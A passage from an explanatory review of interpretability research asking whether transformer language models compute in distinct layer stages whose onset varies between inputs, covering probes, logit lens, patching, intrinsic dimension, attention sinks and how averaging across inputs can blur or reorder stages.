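# Finding processing stages inside transformers when their timing differs between inputs

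## What counts as a processing stage, and what it means for its timing to vary

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a fixed stack of layers before it predicts the next token. A model with 32 layers applies all 32 to every token, whether the next one is easy or hard to predict. Researchers often describe this computation as a series of processing stages, for instance an early one that pieces words together from fragments and a late one that settles the prediction. It is still unknown whether the computation divides up this way and, if it does, whether a given stage starts at the same layer for every input. The timing matters in practice because anyone who inspects or edits a model's state at layer 15 assumes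 that layer 15 does much the same job each time.

### How a token passes through the layers

The model begins by looking up a starting vector for each token, the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described everything after that as reading and writing: each layer takes in a projection of the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ stands for what layer $\ell$ computes, then

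$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the last vector equals the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' contributions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes out in full. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at one position after one layer a hidden state. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer actively removes it. After the last layer, the model's output head turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

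Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention heads copy information from the hidden states of earlier tokens into that of the current token. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, and researchers credit it with much of the recall of stored facts. An attention head in layer 10 can draw only on what the other positions held after layer 9, so if an earlier word does not get its proper meaning until layer 20, the head in layer 10 can use only an incomplete representation of it.

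### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to recover some property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. If a probe succeeds at layer 6, then layer 6 carries the information, but the model may not use it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeats a warning common in the field that probes can learn to rely on features unrelated to the model's performance.

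The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output head to a hidden state from partway up the stack:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U,$$

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix of the output head. This amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing, and it gives the next token that the model would favour if the stack ended there. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 on GPT-2, where it works reasonably well. On other models it can mislead. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the lens's top choice is often just the input token. Their own tuned lens first passes the hidden state through a correction learned separately for each layer. Anyone who wants to date a computation has to keep this in mind: an answer that shows up late under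 the logit lens may have arrived late, or it may have been there all along in a form that the output head cannot decode.

Activation patching changes the model's computation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical design with three runs. In the clean run, the model answers a question normally. In the corrupted run, the researchers add random noise to the embedding of the question's subject. In the patched run, they repeat the clean run but swap in the corrupted hidden state at a single layer and position, then record how far the probability of the right answer falls. A large fall means that this layer and position mattered. Patchscopes, a related method, inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt worded so that the model's continuation describes what it encodes.

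### Depth and position

A computation can move up through the layers at one position or along the text from one position to the next. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that does both. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes two steps, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Using Patchscopes, they found Lennon encoded at the token "Imagine" in the early layers, and Ono at the final "is", mostly in later layers. Across the questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the intermediate entity (here, Lennon) first appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 on average, and the final answer at layer 13.5.

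The position axis becomes much longer when a model generates text. The model runs through all its layers for each new token, so a written solution to a maths problem may use two hundred tokens to set up equations and another fifty to check the result. "Recall comes before checking" could therefore be true along the text but false along the layers. A claim about stages needs a stated axis, because otherwise it is unclear what evidence would count against it.

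### Three claims inside the word "stage"

People who report stages in a model usually claim that the model does distinct kinds of work, that these happen in a stable order, and that each begins at a particular layer, called its onset layer, which may differ between inputs. Any of these claims can be false while the others are true.

Residual image-recognition networks do distinct kinds of work in a stable order, and the timing doesn't vary between images. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) uses "stage" for a group of layers between two points where the vectors change size, and argues that the level of abstraction changes at those points. The designer fixed these boundaries, so every image crosses them at the same layer. Language models have no built-in boundaries of this kind, so researchers have to look for stage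 boundaries in the data.

Distinct steps can also lack a stable order. Liu and colleagues measured when each intermediate answer could first be decoded in chains of up to four facts. Two-fact questions followed the expected order, but for four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appeared at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer appeared at the subject (layer 5.6). The reversal is less clear in GPT-J, the other model they tested, where the final answer to four-fact questions still came well after the first intermediate one (layer 9.5 against 5.4). Their explanation is that shallow layers recall a broad set of associated facts at once and deeper attention layers then pick out the relevant one. On this account, recall and selection still happen in order, even when the individual facts in the chain do not. Whether stages have a stable order therefore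 depends partly on how broadly a stage is defined.

Biran and colleagues report that onsets differ between inputs, with intermediate answers such as "Lennon" tending to emerge at higher layers when the model went on to fail. The gap was wide in LLaMA 3 8B (layer 8.9 when right, 11.9 when wrong), but it was reversed in two of their six models, and the right and wrong cases are different questions. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) make a better-controlled comparison in *Racing Thoughts*. They gave Gemma 2 9B short texts such as "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank," followed by a question about the bank, and then added unrelated sentences around the first one, keeping the word and the clue the same. With the added sentences, the right sense of "bank" tended to become decodable at later layers.

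Variable timing alone is weak evidence for stages. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that models settle easy predictions, such as function words, in early layers and harder ones, such as recalled facts, in later layers. Distinct stages could produce that pattern, but so could a stack in which every layer does the same kind of work and easy inputs need fewer layers.

The term "onset layer" also has a looser use. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) defines it as the first layer at which the readability of answers, measured over many questions, gets halfway from chance to its peak. In Llama-3.1-8B, readability jumps from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. Such a steep jump suggests that many of the answers become readable at the same layer, but it doesn't show at which layer any particular answer does. Here, an onset layer is always defined for a single input.

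### Does one step wait for the last to finish?

Psychologists argued over stages long before transformers existed, and the dispute is clearest in the study of reading aloud. Robidoux and Besner (2017) describe the positions in *Reading Aloud*. In a discrete system, which they trace to Saul Sternberg's work of the 1960s, each stage finishes before it passes anything on. In a cascaded system, which James McClelland proposed in 1979, each process passes on partial results as soon as it has them. A further variant, interactive activation, adds feedback from later processes to earlier ones. A transformer cannot have such feedback within a single pass, because no layer sends anything to an earlier one.

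The accounts make different predictions about reaction times. Suppose blurred print slows one stage and a word's rarity slows another. If the stages are discrete, the two delays should add up. If blur and rarity interact, so that blur delays rare words more, then either both affect at least one of the same stages or the processes overlap. Robidoux and Besner use a 2008 experiment by Shannon O'Malley and Besner as their test case, in which people read the same words in two kinds of list. The times are the average number of milliseconds until the reader spoke.

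| List | Words | Clear print | Degraded print | Cost of degraded print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | common | 470 | 576 | 106 |
| Words only | rare | 481 | 602 | 121 |
| Words mixed with non-words | common | 506 | 614 | 108 |
| Words mixed with non-words | rare | 513 | 624 | 111 |

When the list contained only words, degraded print slowed rare words by 15 milliseconds more than common ones. When the list also included made-up words, the difference shrank to 3 milliseconds, so the delays from degraded print and word rarity added together. Robidoux and Besner could not get a leading cascaded model of reading to reproduce both patterns without also changing how much degraded print slowed common words, which hardly changed for human readers (106 and 108 milliseconds). They concluded that readers switch, and that at least one process becomes discrete when made-up words are present.

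As Robidoux and Besner acknowledge, McClelland had already shown that a cascade can produce additive delays under certain conditions. This weakens the inference. A cascade can also have stages. In *The cognitive chronometric architecture of reading aloud*, Gould, Cummine and Borowsky (2012) interpret their reaction times as evidence for at least two cascaded stages, meaning separate kinds of work that overlap in time.

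A transformer has no reaction time in this sense, since every token goes through all the layers. The nearest counterpart is the layer at which a result can first be decoded or first has an effect. If steps were discrete, a delay in one should delay the next by about as much. In a cascade, the next step would start on schedule with poor input, which would lead to errors. Lepori and colleagues describe something close to a cascade. The question's tokens attend most to "bank" in the middle layers, and by about layer 20 the logit lens shows which answer the model will give. Clarification of "bank" after that point comes too late to affect the answer. When the researchers copied the word's later hidden state back into an earlier layer, accuracy rose. It rose about as much when they froze the copied state so that the intervening layers could not process it further, which suggests that the problem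 is the order of events rather than a shortage of computation. The averages from Biran and colleagues look more like a delay in one step delaying the next. In LLaMA 3 8B's wrong answers, the first step came 3.0 layers later than in its right ones, and the second came 3.7 layers later. However, these figures cover different questions, and the figure for the second step includes only the 40% of wrong cases in which the target could be decoded at all.

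### Many layers, one kind of work

The more radical alternative is that the layers do not divide the labour at all. Under the iterative refinement hypothesis, also called iterative inference, the hidden state is a provisional estimate that each layer improves a little. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, contrasts this with the circuit hypothesis, in which individual components have specialised roles along distinct pathways.

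Greff and colleagues gave refinement an exact form. Let $A_i$ be the value towards which feature $i$ is converging and $a_i^k$ its value after layer $k$ of a stage. If the layers are all estimating the same feature, the error should average out to zero over inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0,$$

and its spread should shrink from layer to layer. In a 50-layer image network tested on 5,000 pictures, the average error was close to zero in three of the four stages, and the spread did shrink. Their proposal is compatible with stages, because refinement happens inside each one and the kind of work changes between them.

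For language models, the most direct test comes from Belrose and colleagues. If layers refine a prediction, each update should push the hidden state in the direction that lowers the prediction error. In Pythia 6.9B, every layer's updates did so at least 95% of the time. The alignment was far stronger than chance, but the cosine between the update and that direction never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so the component along that direction accounts for at most 0.25% of an update's squared length. The result establishes that layers share a tendency to lower the error, but nearly all of each update could still serve more specialised functions.

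More recent evidence suggests that most layers do similar work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that language models use most of their layers much like an ensemble whose outputs are averaged, with many layers making comparable contributions and most not building new structures from the previous layer's results. This still leaves room for a few layers where the work changes. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages common to all the models it studied and describes one of them as iterative refinement. It also warns that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that particular kinds of token probably follow their own dynamics.

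### How a fixed stack can keep variable time

The weights of a layer are the same for every input, so it may seem odd that a step could start at layer 9 for one sentence and layer 12 for another. What varies is which weights come into play. An attention head computes its pattern afresh from the hidden states $x$ in front of it,

$$A = \text{softmax}(x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed and everything else depends on the text. A head that looks for a resolved name will find nothing to copy until some earlier layer has written one. Greff and colleagues cite a similar observation from highway networks, forerunners of the residual design in which adjustable gates control how much each unit changes. For any single input few gates were open, while the average over all inputs showed activity spread widely.

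Variable timing also requires that more than one layer can do the same task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes how this might work, as a consequence of iterative inference. An early component writes a signal into the residual stream that a task is needed. Several later heads can do the task, and the first to detect the signal does it. That head probably also writes a signal that the task is complete, which stops the others from repeating it. The onset would then depend on when the first signal appears. This mechanism is still a conjecture.

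A stage that starts too late can fail if the remaining layers lack the knowledge it needs. Biran and colleagues explain many of the failures on their two-step questions this way. They took hidden states from later layers, inserted them at earlier ones and let the model run on, so that it had another chance to use the earlier layers' knowledge. In up to 66% of the cases that the model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is an upper bound, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works.

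It is less clear that hard inputs make a model compute in more steps. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how sensitive each layer is to the layers before it. If complex examples took more steps, this sensitivity should increase with complexity, but it seemed not to, and the second half of the layers appeared underused. This seems to conflict with the finding in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that harder predictions settle later, but the two studies measured different things. A prediction can settle later because later layers keep adjusting the scores, even if the model does not use a longer chain of steps that each depend on the previous one.

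## Stages reported when measurements are averaged layer by layer

Most of the evidence for stages comes from plotting a measurement against layer depth. Researchers run a model on many texts, measure something after every layer, average over the texts, and look for depths where the curve bends. They use very different measurements, such as how much removing a layer harms the model or how many dimensions the hidden states fill. The bends don't all occur at the same depths, and some have little to do with the text the model is reading.

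### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues first altered the layers of four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, which had 12 to 48 layers, and ran them on a million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. In one experiment they deleted a layer, so that the residual stream skipped it. In the other they swapped two adjacent layers, running layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. After each change they recorded how often the model's most likely next token stayed the same, how far its probabilities moved overall (the KL divergence), and whether its predictions became more or less certain.

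With a layer deleted or swapped, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers held up better. The range apparently leaves out the first layer, since deleting or swapping it ruins the model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over the vocabulary. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, while GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Changes to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping did less than deleting. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia partly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

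The mild effect of swapping adjacent layers has been taken as evidence that some operations can run in either order. Such a mild effect would be surprising if each layer needed the finished result of the one just below it. The layers could still have an order on a coarser scale, because swapping neighbours doesn't test whether layer 5 could do the job of layer 20.

### The four proposed stages

Deleting layers separates those at either end of the stack from those in the middle, but it gives little evidence about how to divide the middle. Lad and colleagues combined several other measurements to do that and arrived at four stages.

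| Proposed stage | Rough place | Proposed work | Measured signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | joins fragments into words and names | deletion and swapping are catastrophic; attention is more local than later on |
| Feature engineering | up to about halfway | builds up features of the token in its context | probes and patching have more success, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
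| Prediction ensembling | from about halfway | turns features into candidates for the next token | feed-forward networks contribute more; "prediction neurons" appear |
| Residual sharpening | last few layers | removes features that only add noise | "suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons; the prediction becomes more certain |

Prediction neurons raise the probability of particular tokens and suppression neurons lower it. "Local" attention means attention to the previous five tokens.

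Some of these stages have stronger evidence than others. For feature engineering, much of the probing and patching evidence comes from earlier papers on particular kinds of knowledge, such as places and dates. Lad and colleagues add a logit-lens curve, which stays far from the final prediction through the first half of the model's layers. Because the logit lens can miss progress, a flat curve is weak evidence that the model has made none.

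An experiment by Lad and colleagues supports residual sharpening. They took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice, as in 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating layers from the second half of a model made its final prediction more certain than usual, as expected if late layers sharpen the prediction. Repeats at around 80 to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores.

The paper gives two caveats. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and the stages describe aggregates, so individual tokens may depart from them, for instance when the model has to recall a fact. The second caveat is more serious here because an average over a million tokens could show four stages at depths where few individual tokens go through those stages.

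### Counting the dimensions of a cloud of hidden states

Other researchers look for stages without deciding in advance what the model might be doing. One measure they use is the intrinsic dimension of the cloud of points formed by the hidden states of many inputs after the same layer. Each point may have 4,096 coordinates, but if the cloud lies along a curved sheet, two numbers are enough to locate a point on it, so the cloud's intrinsic dimension is two.

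Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimated it from the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If the density of points is locally constant, the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ follows

$$P(\mu \le x) = 1 - x^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Half the ratios then lie below $2^{1/d}$. In 5 dimensions the second neighbour is typically about 15% farther away than the first, and in 32 dimensions only about 2%. The estimator runs this backwards, from the observed ratios to $d$.

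In a protein model with 3 billion parameters, the dimension rose to about 32 within the first third of the layers, fell to between 5 and 7 for a long plateau, and rose again at the end. Image models also had an early peak, but their dimension fell only to about 22, at around 40% of the depth, and the two larger ones then had a second, shallower peak. A second measure, the share of nearest neighbours that each point keeps from one layer to the next, changed at similar depths. In the protein models, it was about one half during the first 40% of the layers and, in the larger models, over 90% on the plateau. So the early layers change which proteins count as similar, and the plateau layers mostly preserve those similarities.

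Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a related estimator to five language models of similar size, each with 32 layers. They used the hidden state of the last token in 20-token sequences, with 50,000 sequences from each of three collections of text. In four of the models, the dimension began to peak at about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23, so relative depth alone can't explain where the peak falls.

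Two controls make this result more convincing. The dimension stayed low throughout when Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and the peak was absent before training. The peak therefore depends on learned processing of ordered text. Probes for syntax and meaning also went from poor to fairly good performance around the peak. Valeriani and colleagues find the most meaningful representations in the valley after the first peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models first process meaning during the peak itself. The evidence for language favours Cheng and colleagues, since Valeriani and colleagues concentrated on proteins and images.

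Cheng and colleagues also report that models whose peak starts earlier tend to be better at language modelling. They measure this onset for each model as a whole, averaging over thousands of texts, so it doesn't show whether the peak starts earlier for some texts than for others.

### Similarity between layers

A different approach compares the layers with one another. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes a fixed set of inputs and records, for each layer, how similar every pair of inputs is at that layer. This gives one table of similarities per layer. After centring the tables $K_i$ and $K_j$ of two layers, CKA measures how well they match:

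$$\text{CKA}(i,j) = \frac{\text{tr}(K_i K_j)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(K_i^2)\,\text{tr}(K_j^2)}}.$$

A similarity of 1 means two layers arrange the inputs in the same way, up to scale. If representations change steadily from layer to layer, a plot of all pairs of layers shows a band of high similarity along the diagonal. Sharp changes between stages would appear as square blocks.

In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) report three such blocks, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialization. They mainly measured how each layer changes its input. They collected hidden states from 2,000 Wikipedia sequences and found the matrix $T_i$ that best maps the states at layer $i$ to those at layer $i+1$. They then calculated this matrix's effective rank, the number of directions in which it has an appreciable effect. A low effective rank means that the layer, as far as a linear map can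 describe it, compresses its input into fewer dimensions.

For GPT-2, the effective rank is 683, 740 and 728 in the first three layers. It drops to 323 in the fourth, then rises with every layer to 756 in the last. This drop, a quarter of the way through the model, is the only abrupt change, with no comparable change where compression is supposed to end and specialization begin. When Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonlinear features of the hidden states, the effective rank stayed high in every layer, so even the drop depends on describing the layers with linear maps.

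In their table for GPT-2, Fu and colleagues also assign each layer a role, such as "Syntax Analysis" for two layers in the middle and "Semantic Core" for the next two. They took these roles from earlier research on BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, rather than from the CAST measurements. BERT is a doubtful source of labels for GPT-2's layers, because in CAST its close relative RoBERTa doesn't show the compression that GPT-2 does.

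### Attention, mixing and compression

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) offers the proposal with the most precise mechanism. It concerns the marker that many models place at the beginning of every text. The marker carries no meaning, but attention heads often give it much of their weight, which makes it an "attention sink". The researchers counted a head as a sink if the attention it gave the marker, averaged over all positions, was at least 0.3. They also computed a mixing score, the average entropy of the attention weights, which is high when heads gather information from many tokens.

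To measure compression, they stacked the hidden states of all the tokens in a text into a matrix $X$ with singular values $\sigma_j$ and calculated

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

The entropy $H$ is close to zero when nearly all of the matrix's size lies along one direction.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran six models on 7,500 school maths problems. In each model, the marker's hidden state grew a thousandfold or more at some early layer. As it grew, the entropy fell and the share of sink heads rose. From this they propose three phases. Up to about 20% of the depth, attention mixes information broadly. From 20% to 85%, the representation is compressed and heads that attend to the marker contribute almost nothing. In the last 15%, the vectors return to similar lengths and attention becomes local.

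They also proved that the growth of one vector forces the entropy down, and the argument is short. Let $M$ be the squared length of the marker's vector $x_0$ and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value is at least as large as the squared size of $X$ along any single direction. Choosing the direction of $x_0$ gives

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R,$$

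where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the other vectors point the same way. The leading direction then accounts for at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total. If the marker's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 100 others, that share is 99.99%, whatever those 100 vectors contain.

An experiment on LLaMA3 8B confirmed the cause. When the researchers removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the marker, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. Mathematically, however, the drop in entropy mostly reflects the marker, so the hidden states of the actual words could be as varied as before despite the "compression".

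This also explains an apparent contradiction with the work on intrinsic dimension. Both studies used Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 3 8B, and Cheng and colleagues find unusually high intrinsic dimension at depths that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call compressed. Cheng and colleagues compare the last tokens of thousands of different texts, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measure compression across the tokens within one text, where the marker can outweigh the rest.

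The marker's growth happens at the same layer for every input, always layer 5 in Pythia 410M. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. Causal attention is enough to guarantee it: the marker comes first and can't attend to anything after it, so its hidden states are the same in every text that opens with it. This fixed onset is no reason to expect that processing which depends on the words will also start at a fixed layer. Even the sinks, which start at the same depth for every prompt, vary in strength between prompts, mainly in the middle layers.

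Not all transformers have a compression phase. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found one in a standard model but no clear sign of it in models with gated attention, which can directly reduce a head's output. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that looped models, which run the same layers several times, don't show the phase consistently.

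### Where the boundaries fall

Measured as a share of total depth, the main proposals compare as follows.

| Study | Measurement | Where the changes fall |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | layer damage, attention, logit lens, neuron types | after the first layers, about 50%, last few layers |
| Valeriani and colleagues | intrinsic dimension, proteins and images | early peak ends at about 33 to 40%; another rise later |
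| Cheng and colleagues | intrinsic dimension, language | peak from about 20 to 63%; in OPT, 53 to 72% |
| Fu and colleagues | effective rank of layer maps, GPT-2 | sharp drop at about 25%, then a gradual rise |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | attention and compression | up to 20%, about 85% |

Researchers broadly agree that the beginning and end of the stack differ from the middle. The early change usually falls in the first third. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' figure of 20% is an upper one, because in their data the mixing phase lasts only one layer in some models. Researchers disagree most about the halfway point, where Lad and colleagues see the model begin to form predictions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' three-phase scheme has no boundary there, although they note that performance on generation tasks improves mostly in the second half of their long middle phase.

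*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) discusses the four stages alongside a two-part account, in which early layers make a prediction from word statistics and later layers correct it using context. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports the same general order, from local to abstract to prediction, in a transformer trained on synthetic data with fully controlled statistics. The middle layers represented the deepest hidden structure of the data, and the second half of the network refined the prediction. This makes the order more plausible, but it doesn't establish where the boundaries lie in a model trained on ordinary text.

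### Boundaries at one quarter and three quarters

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) seem to report much closer agreement in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*. They treat the sequence of hidden states as a path and describe three phases with the same proportional boundaries in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. They used 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, generally averaged the hidden states over all positions in a prompt, and measured the cosine similarity between each layer's average and the next. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.55 in the first phase, 0.70 to 0.85 in the second and 0.60 to 0.70 in the third.

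The paper gives the boundaries as $\lfloor L/4 \rfloor$ and $\lfloor 3L/4 \rfloor$, where $L$ is the number of layers, and describes no procedure for estimating them. The formula puts the boundaries at layers 3 and 9 in a 12-layer model, 5 and 16 in a 22-layer model, and 7 and 21 in a 28-layer model. Because the formula sets them at about the same relative depth in every model, the agreement between models is not a measurement, although Pandey and colleagues may have looked at the curves first and picked round fractions that fitted.

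As a control, Pandey and colleagues ran the prompts through a model with random, untrained weights and found similarity above 0.92 at every layer. If a layer's addition is at right angles to the existing vector, a similarity above 0.92 means the addition is less than about 43% as long as that vector. An untrained network whose layers add comparatively little would therefore give a flat, high curve. The control suggests that training creates the dips in similarity, but it can't show that there are three phases or that they change at one quarter and three quarters. To show that, the researchers would have to estimate the boundaries on some prompts and check them on others, and compare three phases with two, four or a smooth curve.

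Another reason to be cautious about the paper's numbers is that the caption of its figure on ambiguous words refers to a ratio "in mock data" without explaining whether the plotted results come from a real model. The paper's boundaries shouldn't count as independent support for the three-phase schemes.

### The case that most layers do the same work

The strongest evidence against dividing the middle layers into stages comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, which measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state of individual tokens. In Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly a right angle. For 99.6% of tokens, each layer in between turned it by a similar, much smaller angle of about 0.45 radians (26 degrees). The hidden states of the other 0.4% hardly turned in the middle layers, and the tokens that the researchers inspected from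 this group were the first in their documents. This fits the work on attention sinks, since a vector that has become very long is hard to turn.

In deeper Pythia models, the turns were proportionally smaller throughout the middle layers, which suggests that a deeper model splits similar work into smaller steps. If the extra layers added new steps to the computation, the early layers should look the same in shallow and deep models, with the new steps coming after them.

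The study also distinguishes two ways that many layers could do one kind of work, by how fast a model's loss (its prediction error) should fall as the number of layers $\ell$ grows. In the first, each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the whole transformation and contributes an error of about $1/\ell$. Independent errors partly cancel, so $\ell$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{\ell} \cdot 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to $1/\ell$. In the second, the layers take small steps along a smooth path. Each step has an error of about $1/\ell^2$, and the same reasoning gives a loss proportional to $1/\ell^3$.

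A fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models of many sizes, gave an exponent of $1.2 \pm 0.3$. This is much closer to the value expected from averaging than to the value expected from a smooth path. The directions of successive updates also had little relation to one another, which again suggests averaging. However, the fit has seven free parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same scaling.

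These results weaken any scheme in which each layer adds its own level of abstraction, but they are less of a problem for one with a few stages of many layers each. An angle measures the size of a change but not what changed, so two layers can each turn a vector by 26 degrees while doing quite different things. The study itself allows for functional groups of layers, with averaging inside each group. It traced how Pythia 12B completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and found that an earlier group of layers retrieves associations with the Space Needle and a later group extracts "Seattle".

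Measurements of intrinsic dimension are also evidence against a single process of refinement across all layers. If every layer moved the hidden state gradually toward its final form, layers near the peak in intrinsic dimension should already predict how later layers arrange the inputs. Cheng and colleagues found that they don't, although different models predict one another's arrangements at the peak. On present evidence, the layers most likely form a few broad regions, with much redundancy within each. The regions at the ends of the stack are the easiest to distinguish, and the boundaries in the middle are the least certain.

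### What the averages leave open

Suppose that some measurement jumps from 0 to 1 when a stage begins, and that the onset layer for input $i$ is $\tau_i$. The average over $N$ inputs after layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar m(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\tau_i \le \ell],$$

which is just the share of inputs in which the stage has already begun. If the onsets are spread evenly over layers 10 to 20, the average climbs steadily across those layers. It would look the same if every input changed gradually from layer 10 to layer 20. The fuzzy boundaries that Lad and colleagues describe could therefore be fuzzy in each token, or sharp in each token and merely at different depths. A steep average is more informative, because it leaves little room for the onsets to vary, at least in what that measurement detects.

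Researchers can make some of these measurements on one input at a time. Each token has its own logit-lens curve and angles between layers, and each text has its own mixing score. Researchers could therefore use data they already have to recover differences that were lost in averaging.

Intrinsic dimension, CKA and the CAST matrices can only be computed from many inputs at the same layer, so they necessarily align inputs by layer number. If half the texts have entered a new stage by layer 8 and half have not, the sample at layer 8 contains two kinds of hidden state, and the intrinsic dimension measured there is that of the mixture.

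## How comparing inputs at the same layer or position can hide or reorder stages

Fixed alignment compares inputs layer by layer, as if each stage began at the same depth in every input. When the depths differ, averaging across inputs blurs sharp steps into a ramp and can put two events in the wrong order. A made-up numerical example illustrates how large both errors can get, and a dispute over BERT shows that the ordering error is a concern in practice.

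### A ramp made of steps

Suppose a model has 24 layers, and a probe at each layer tries to tell whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. In every sentence this becomes readable all at once, at an onset layer somewhere from 8 to 16, and each of those nine layers is the onset for one ninth of the sentences. Before the onset the probe can only guess, so it is right half the time. Afterwards it is always right. By layer 12 the switch has happened in five ninths of the sentences, and the average accuracy is

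$$\tfrac{5}{9}\times 100\% + \tfrac{4}{9}\times 50\% = 77.8\%.$$

| Layer | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 50% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 100% |

The curve climbs by 5.6 points a layer, although nothing changes gradually in any individual sentence. The probe's confidence on single sentences would show that the change is abrupt. At layer 12, its confidence would be close to 100% for some sentences and close to 50% for the rest, whereas a gradual process would leave most of them in between.

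Reducing the curve to one number doesn't help much. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports the range of layers that reach at least 95% of peak performance and the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak. Both are sensible precautions against noise when picking a single best layer out of 49, but they don't account for variable timing. In the made-up example, the 95% rule gives layer 16, the onset of the slowest sentences. A halfway rule like the one in *The Shape of Wisdom* gives layer 12, the median onset, but neither number shows that the onsets are spread over nine layers.

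### An order reversed by the choice of inputs

Now suppose that event A always comes two layers before event B. In easy inputs they happen at layers 6 and 8, and in hard inputs at layers 14 and 16. A researcher measures A on a test set that is 80% hard and B on a different one that is 20% hard. The mean layers are

$$\text{A: } 0.8\times 14 + 0.2\times 6 = 12.4, \qquad \text{B: } 0.2\times 16 + 0.8\times 8 = 9.6.$$

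B now seems to come 2.8 layers before A, although it comes after A in every input. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled in different proportions. If $p$ is the share of hard inputs in A's test set and $q$ the share in B's, B appears to come $2 + 8(q-p)$ layers after A. The order flips when the share of hard inputs in A's test set is more than 25 percentage points higher than in B's.

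Measuring both events on the same inputs makes $p$ equal to $q$ and gives the right answer. This is often difficult because a dataset labeled for one task may not be labeled for another.

### The pipeline in BERT

Before neural networks became standard, language software often ran as a pipeline of separate programs. One tagged parts of speech, others worked out the grammar, found names and identified who did what to whom, and another linked pronouns to what they referred to. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* whether BERT goes through the same steps in the same order.

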